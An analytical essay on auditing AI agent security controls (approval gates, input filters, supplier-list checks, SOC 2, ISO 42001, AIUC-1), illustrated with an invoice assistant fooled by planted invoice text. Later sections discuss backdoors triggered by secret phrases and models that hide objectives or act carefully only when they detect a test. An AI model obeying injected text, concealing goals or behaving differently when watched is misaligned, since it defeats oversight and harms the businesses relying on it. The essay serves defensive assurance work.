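Even a complete and correctly labelled list of incidents would be little help in judging controls unless it recorded which ones were in place. Judging a control also requires knowing how many agents ran with and without it. Suppose 10,000 agents are in use, 9,000 of them in a sandbox, and 50 cause serious harm in a year. If 40 of those 50 were in a sandbox, the rate of harm was 0.44% with a sandbox and 1% without, even though most of the agents that caused harm had one. Comparing these rates could still mislead, since careful companies may be more likely to install sandboxes, and companies with a sandbox may give their agents riskier work.

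Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with automatic review is one of very few published sources that report a rate of harm under each control.

ReversingLabs writes that OWASP now has evidence for its advice to contain a fooled model, which practitioners previously had to take on faith. The incident data partly supports this claim. Excessive agency ranks high in both the vote and the incident records, so agents with too much power seem to be a common source of trouble, and a company would be sensible to check for this early. But the records don't test whether containment works, so the case for it still rests mainly on the reasoning behind it and on the test results.

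Successful containment is also hard to find in public records. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Log entries seldom reach public incident databases, so those databases mostly contain cases where such limits on access were missing or failed.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, draws a different lesson from OWASP's list. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can inspect and approve it beforehand, and that more gates and policy engines won't change this. He would focus on detecting failures quickly, finding their cause and preventing a repeat. He underestimates what companies can settle in advance, since they can set an agent's permissions without predicting what it will attempt. But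 he is right that companies need better information about failures, including the ones that did no damage. For the invoice assistant, it would be useful to record that planted text reached the model, that the model tried to pay a new account, and that the supplier list blocked the payment.

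## Whether an audit or certificate shows that a control works

An auditor would also want the record of a blocked payment, as evidence that a control worked outside a test. Most companies that buy an agent can't attack it themselves or read its supplier's logs, so they rely on an auditor's report or certificate. How much they can learn from it depends on whether the auditor read a policy, checked the settings, sampled the records or tried an attack.

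### How auditors judge a control

NIST publishes a method, SP 800-53A, for assessing the controls in its general catalogue. In the assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors check whether the organisation has implemented a control correctly, whether the control operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. They do this by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing, according to The Art of Service's *RMF Assess Step*, a commercial compliance guide. The draft of the current edition of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), came with a warning that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

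The answers can differ for the same control, as with a correctly installed filter that misses most attacks.

Many software buyers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls, as designed on a particular date, would meet their objectives if the supplier ran them as described (design effectiveness). A Type 2 report also covers whether the supplier did run them as described over a period, often six or twelve months (operating effectiveness). *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) similarly distinguishes "adequate" controls, which suit the risk, from "effective" ones, which are backed by operational evidence.

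Neither type of SOC 2 report requires the auditor to attack the system, so what a report shows depends largely on how the supplier words the control objective. If the objective is to screen every incoming attachment, an auditor can confirm by inspection that the supplier does so. But if the objective is that planted instructions never change the payments the assistant makes, even an opinion on the design needs evidence of how many attacks the filter stops. Suppliers write the description of their own controls, so they have a reason to prefer an objective that is easier to meet.

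### Human approval, from policy to test

Suppose the company that runs the invoice assistant has a written policy requiring human approval for high-risk actions. The policy shows that someone decided to require approval, and perhaps who is responsible for that decision, but the software may still let payments through without approval.

The auditor next looks at the configuration. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, publishes a set of checks for the controls in OWASP's 2025 LLM list. Its check for human approval examines whether approval gates "are defined" for every action that the operator has designated as high-risk. A pass shows that the design includes those gates, but the operator chose which actions they cover. The assistant would still pass if the operator had left out changes to saved supplier details. Planted text could then lead the assistant to replace Acme's account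 number, and a later payment to "Acme" might need no approval.

LatticeFlow tests rate limits by sending more requests than the declared limit allows and checking that the system rejects enough of them. An auditor could test the approval gate the same way with little effort, by asking the assistant to pay a new supplier and checking that the payment waits for approval. This would show that the gate works on that route on that day. The auditor would need to repeat the test for other routes to the bank, such as a sub-agent with its own payment tool.

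For operating effectiveness, the auditor might sample 40 payments from the past six months and look for an approval behind each one. Koch and Wellbrock list what a log needs to contain for this to mean much:

- the agent's identity and the authority it was using
- the version of the rule that applied, and the rule's decision
- the state of the relevant records at that moment, such as the supplier list
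- the exact call, including the recipient and amount
- the approval or exception
- a reference from the outside system, such as the bank's transaction number
- a link to the rest of the agent's activity

In one example of an "evidence-poor" failure, a purchasing agent pauses for approval and records that it received it, but not who gave it or what the budget and supplier records showed at the time. Nobody can later establish whether the purchase was sensible.

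Complete logs would show that the finance manager approved each payment before it went out, but not that she read the account number. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An auditor who sampled the logs would have found an approval for every command that needed one, and would have had no reason to doubt the approval gate.

Finding out whether approval prevents harm requires testing the people as well as the software. The company could slip a few false invoices into the manager's ordinary work and count how many she refuses, with safeguards to block payment of any she approves. The result would apply only to her, that approval prompt and that kind of fraud. It would also depend on her workload, so a test on a quiet morning would be a poor guide to how many she would catch when busy at the end of the quarter.

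Laws can also require oversight without specifying how to show that it works. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no threshold or method for checking whether they can.

### An input filter, from policy to test

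Like a policy on approval, a policy to filter untrusted input is little evidence that the control works. An auditor can learn from the configuration which filter and version the company runs, at what threshold, and on which channels. The channels matter because a filter that screens the text of emails but not their attachments would miss the invoice.

Every payment leaves a record that an auditor can compare with an approval, but a filter logs any attack it misses as clean text. Six months of logs without an alarm could mean that nobody attacked or that the filter missed every attempt. The logs do show that the filter was running and what it flagged. A company can also send a known test sample through the filter every day, which would reveal whether the filter had stopped working, but not whether it fails on unfamiliar wording.

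An attack test is therefore more important for a filter than for most controls, and LatticeFlow links one to its filtering control. It also has a separate control for testing whether attackers can bypass the guardrails, and sensibly comments that "having guardrails in place is not sufficient". One problem with relying on a pass is that the filtering control covers external content as well as users' messages, while LatticeFlow's description of the test mentions only attacks through "user inputs", so a filter could do well on the test and still fail on a hostile attachment.

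The test also measures whether the AI model resists the attack, so a pass may be due to the model rather than the filter. An auditor would have to repeat the test with the filter switched off to learn what the filter adds. LatticeFlow uses the same test for input filtering, output filtering and resistance to bypass, so one good result could count as evidence for three controls.

LatticeFlow's framework lists no evaluation for authorisation checks in downstream systems or for enforcing security controls outside the model, although these are among the controls with better evidence behind them. Both depend on each company's own systems, so a standard test would be hard to write. However, a company that wanted a good score might focus its effort on the controls that have tests.

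### What three schemes demand as evidence

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, not a particular agent. Auditors first review documents and the design of the management system, then assess how it operates, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In the second stage, which usually takes one to three weeks, they interview staff and observe their work, according to the Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

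The Cloud Security Alliance has its own assurance scheme, STAR for AI, which builds on its AI Controls Matrix. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell the auditor to verify the results of independent audits, "including supporting testing for functionality, performance, and security". Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* suggest examining SOC 2, ISO 42001 or similar reports where they apply. An audit that follows these guidelines can therefore rely partly on an earlier audit in which nobody tested the controls by attacking them.

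AIUC-1 is a certification for individual AI agents. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author recently joined the AIUC-1 consortium, it has more than 50 safeguards in six domains, certification is annual, and a third party tests agents every quarter. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says that an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

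| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor assesses | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation's AI controls | One agent and the controls around it |
| Attack on the agent | Not among the audit steps described | Security tests, of no specified kind | Required |
| Who tests | The organisation decides | The auditor checks evidence of earlier tests | A third party |
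| How often | Surveillance audits each year, new certificate after three | According to risk, and after significant changes | At least quarterly |

AIUC-1 comes closest to answering NIST's question about outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own tests from "robustness" assessments, which apply independent methods. The Alliance's guidelines for application providers describe something like confirming the developer's tests, while AIUC-1's attack tests seem closer to a robustness assessment.

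Buyers who are shown a certificate still need to ask whether the attackers could revise their attempts, and whether any attack was planted in a document instead of typed by a user. Schellman, another audit firm, says the security domain covers adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks, but this description doesn't specify the type of attack. Buyers also need to ask what counts as passing.

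Audit results mostly go to the company that paid for the audit. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, a certified company receives an audit report with the evaluation results and a badge to display on its website. A buyer has to ask for the report. The guide also says that companies mitigate the vulnerabilities that the tests reveal before the final report. That is a benefit, but a buyer should ask whether anybody attacked the agent again after the fixes.

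Quarterly tests are frequent for an audit, but they may not be frequent enough for an AI agent. If a supplier changes its agent's model at the start of every month and testers attack the agent at the start of every quarter, the version they tested is in use for only one month in three. The Alliance's approach of reassessing after a significant change would suit agents better, provided that a new model counts as a significant change.

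Most of this information about AIUC-1 comes from firms that audit against it, are certified to it or belong to its consortium. Sensiba says that the Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop it, so the three judgements about what evidence an agent needs are not wholly independent.

### Automating the audit

Lupo and colleagues argue that auditors working from documents can't keep up with agents that change and multiply quickly. They want software to collect evidence continuously, record each piece as a success or a failure, and combine the results into a judgement about the system or the whole organisation. They applied the idea to Microsoft 365 Copilot, using the Australian government's guardrails for AI.

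Continuous checking would help with controls that somebody can switch off. If an employee disabled the approval gate in March to clear a backlog, a continuous check would detect it the same day, while an annual auditor might never find out. It would help much less with a filter, because software can confirm all year that the filter is running without testing whether it stops an attack.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to make assessments repeatable by tying them to files in a project's code repository. Their framework has 62 controls. An assessor looks for specified evidence of each one and scores it from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongest). A program then works out how feasible various attacks from MITRE ATLAS would be. It first calculates the strength of each mitigation from the scores:

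$$\mu = \min\Big(\min_{c \in A} s_c,\; \max_{c \in B} s_c\Big)$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of control $c$, $A$ is the set of mandatory controls and $B$ is a set of interchangeable alternatives. If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the mitigation's strength is the smaller of 1 and 2, which is 1. The program gives an attack the highest feasibility rating if any mitigation essential to stopping it has a strength of 0.

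A solver proved that the program always gives a rating and that improving a control never lowers an attack's rated difficulty. These properties are useful in an audit tool because two people who enter the same scores will get the same rating. They don't show that the ratings are right, and Huang and colleagues did not attack any of the projects they assessed.

They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because evidence for the rest seldom appears in a public repository. The unscored controls include the input filter against prompt injection, which earns a top score if it is "continuous & verified", and the control on high-risk capabilities, the rubric's closest equivalent to human approval. The five projects were mostly software for running machine-learning models, and none was an agent like the invoice assistant.

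Two assessors independently scored two of the projects and gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%). In 9 of those 18, both had found no evidence of the control at all. In the 21 cases where at least one assessor found some evidence, they agreed in only 9. All but one of their disagreements were by a single level. Many were about whether a project enforced a practice or only described it in its documentation, which is also the difference between an approval gate and an approval policy.

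Huang and colleagues also copied two projects and added two real controls, an automatic inventory of software components and a security scan of the code. In each project, this changed the rating of one attack technique out of 54. For KServe, adding the file that sets up the scan raised the scanning score from 0 to 3. A 3 is meant for scans that block unsafe changes, but on GitHub blocking normally depends on a setting outside that file, so the score can make the control look stronger than it is.

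An audit can also make a careful organisation look careless. The framework by Huang and colleagues treats missing evidence as a missing control, but they acknowledge that internal security reviews, supplier checks, incident exercises and monitoring mostly leave their evidence outside the material the framework covers.

Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula depends on judgement. When they treated every relevant control as mandatory, all five projects received the worst possible total, both before and after a hypothetical round of improvements. The framework makes an assessor's assumptions visible and easy to repeat, but someone still has to choose them. Huang and colleagues do not claim to predict incidents or certify compliance.

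### Whether behavioural tests can support the claim

Seth and Sankarapu make a more basic objection to the evidence behind certificates. Behavioural tests, including attack tests, record what a model does, but governments increasingly want assurance about properties that may not show in its behaviour, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same results as a model that never had one, so a pass doesn't show that the model has no hidden objective.

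One paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. To strengthen such claims, it proposes adding evidence from inside the model, for example from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It cites an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experimenters had access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

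The argument is weaker for prompt injection. Seth and Sankarapu say that behavioural tests are often adequate for specified robustness, and injection largely fits that description. If the assistant pays a criminal, the tester can see the payment in the simulated bank account and doesn't need to know why the model obeyed. Tests can support a claim that a given attacker, with a given number of attempts, succeeds in at most 2% of cases.

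Tests can't show that no planted text will ever succeed, because there are too many possible texts to try, not because of anything hidden in the model. Looking inside the model might help explain why some attacks work, but it wouldn't obviously rule out all the others.

For controls outside the model, there is often better evidence than the model's behaviour or internal activity. A reviewer can read the code that compares an account number with the supplier list, check that every payment passes through it, and conclude that the assistant can't pay an unlisted account whatever the model does. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls can limit risk as long as they stay intact, but reply that laws often concern the model itself. A company that wants to protect its bank account will usually care more about the controls around the model.

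Their objection applies fully to backdoors. If somebody tampered with the training data so that the model obeys any document containing a secret phrase, testers who don't know the phrase could attack it for months and find nothing. The objection is also serious for agents that overstep without an attacker, since Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models could tell a test from real use. An agent might ask for permission before every payment during an audit and be less careful afterwards. A gate that the agent can't skip would help here too.

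The first half of their definition is also a fair criticism of certificates. If a supplier displays a certificate but keeps the attack results private, outsiders can't repeat even a good test.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors can fairly say that no audit guarantees an outcome. An accountant who signs off a company's accounts has examined a sample of its records and doesn't promise that the company is free of fraud. Seth and Sankarapu note that accounting researchers have written since the 1970s about an "expectation gap" between what auditors can verify and what readers of their reports assume.

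On this view, an audit is worth having because it makes somebody responsible for each control, catches controls that exist only on paper, and makes failures traceable. If the invoice assistant pays a criminal, good records let the company find out whether the gate was off, the manager approved the wrong account, or somebody had altered the supplier list. Each problem has a different remedy. Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that relies on an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier nobody has approved. The company had a list of approved suppliers, but the software didn't check it when sending the order, and a log of the rule's results would show that.

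This is a good defence of auditing approval gates and permissions. It is weaker for filters, because a filter leaves no sign that it missed an attack, although an investigator could still find the planted text in a copy of the original document. The benefit of traceability is also still a prediction. Koch and Wellbrock expect complete records to make disputes cheaper to resolve, but they leave this for later studies to test.

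The reply would also be more convincing if certifiers made equally modest claims about their certificates. BSI, which carries out part of the AIUC-1 audit, says that certification helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". A buyer could reasonably read that as a promise about outcomes.

### What a report on a demonstrated control should state

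A supplier that claims to have shown that a control works, and not merely that it is installed, should give readers enough detail to judge the claim. The entries below are invented and describe a test of the invoice assistant's input filter.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Versions of the model, surrounding software and filter; filter threshold; list of tools; supplier-list rule switched on |
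| Attacker's knowledge | Knew which filter was in use and had a copy of it; did not know the user's exact request |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 100 revisions of the text for each goal, plus two days of an expert's time |
| Trials | 30 goals, each with 20 user requests, for 600 cases; the assistant tried to pay the attacker in 12 cases with the filter and 150 without it; no payment left the bank |
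| Utility | Paid 176 of 200 genuine invoices correctly with the filter and 182 without it |
| Date | 14 to 18 September 2026; repeat after any change of model |

With these figures, a reader could see that the filter cut attempted payments from 25% of cases to 2% and that the supplier list stopped the rest. If the supplier had reported only that no money was lost, readers would have credited the filter with stopping payments that the list stopped. The utility figures show that the filter interfered with six genuine invoices in 200. The report gives the number of goals as well as the number of cases because cases that share a goal are not independent.

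Some of the rules that Seth and Sankarapu propose for tests of a model's internals would improve attack tests too. An independent body would set the minimum standard before the test, so that the supplier and its tester couldn't agree on an easier one. The computing budget would also be fixed in advance, and the tester would publish the result even if the system failed.

A supplier can report how often attacks succeeded, what broad kinds they were and how much effort they took without giving anyone a usable attack. Suppliers may object that publishing results helps attackers, but that is a good reason to withhold only the text of the attacks that worked.
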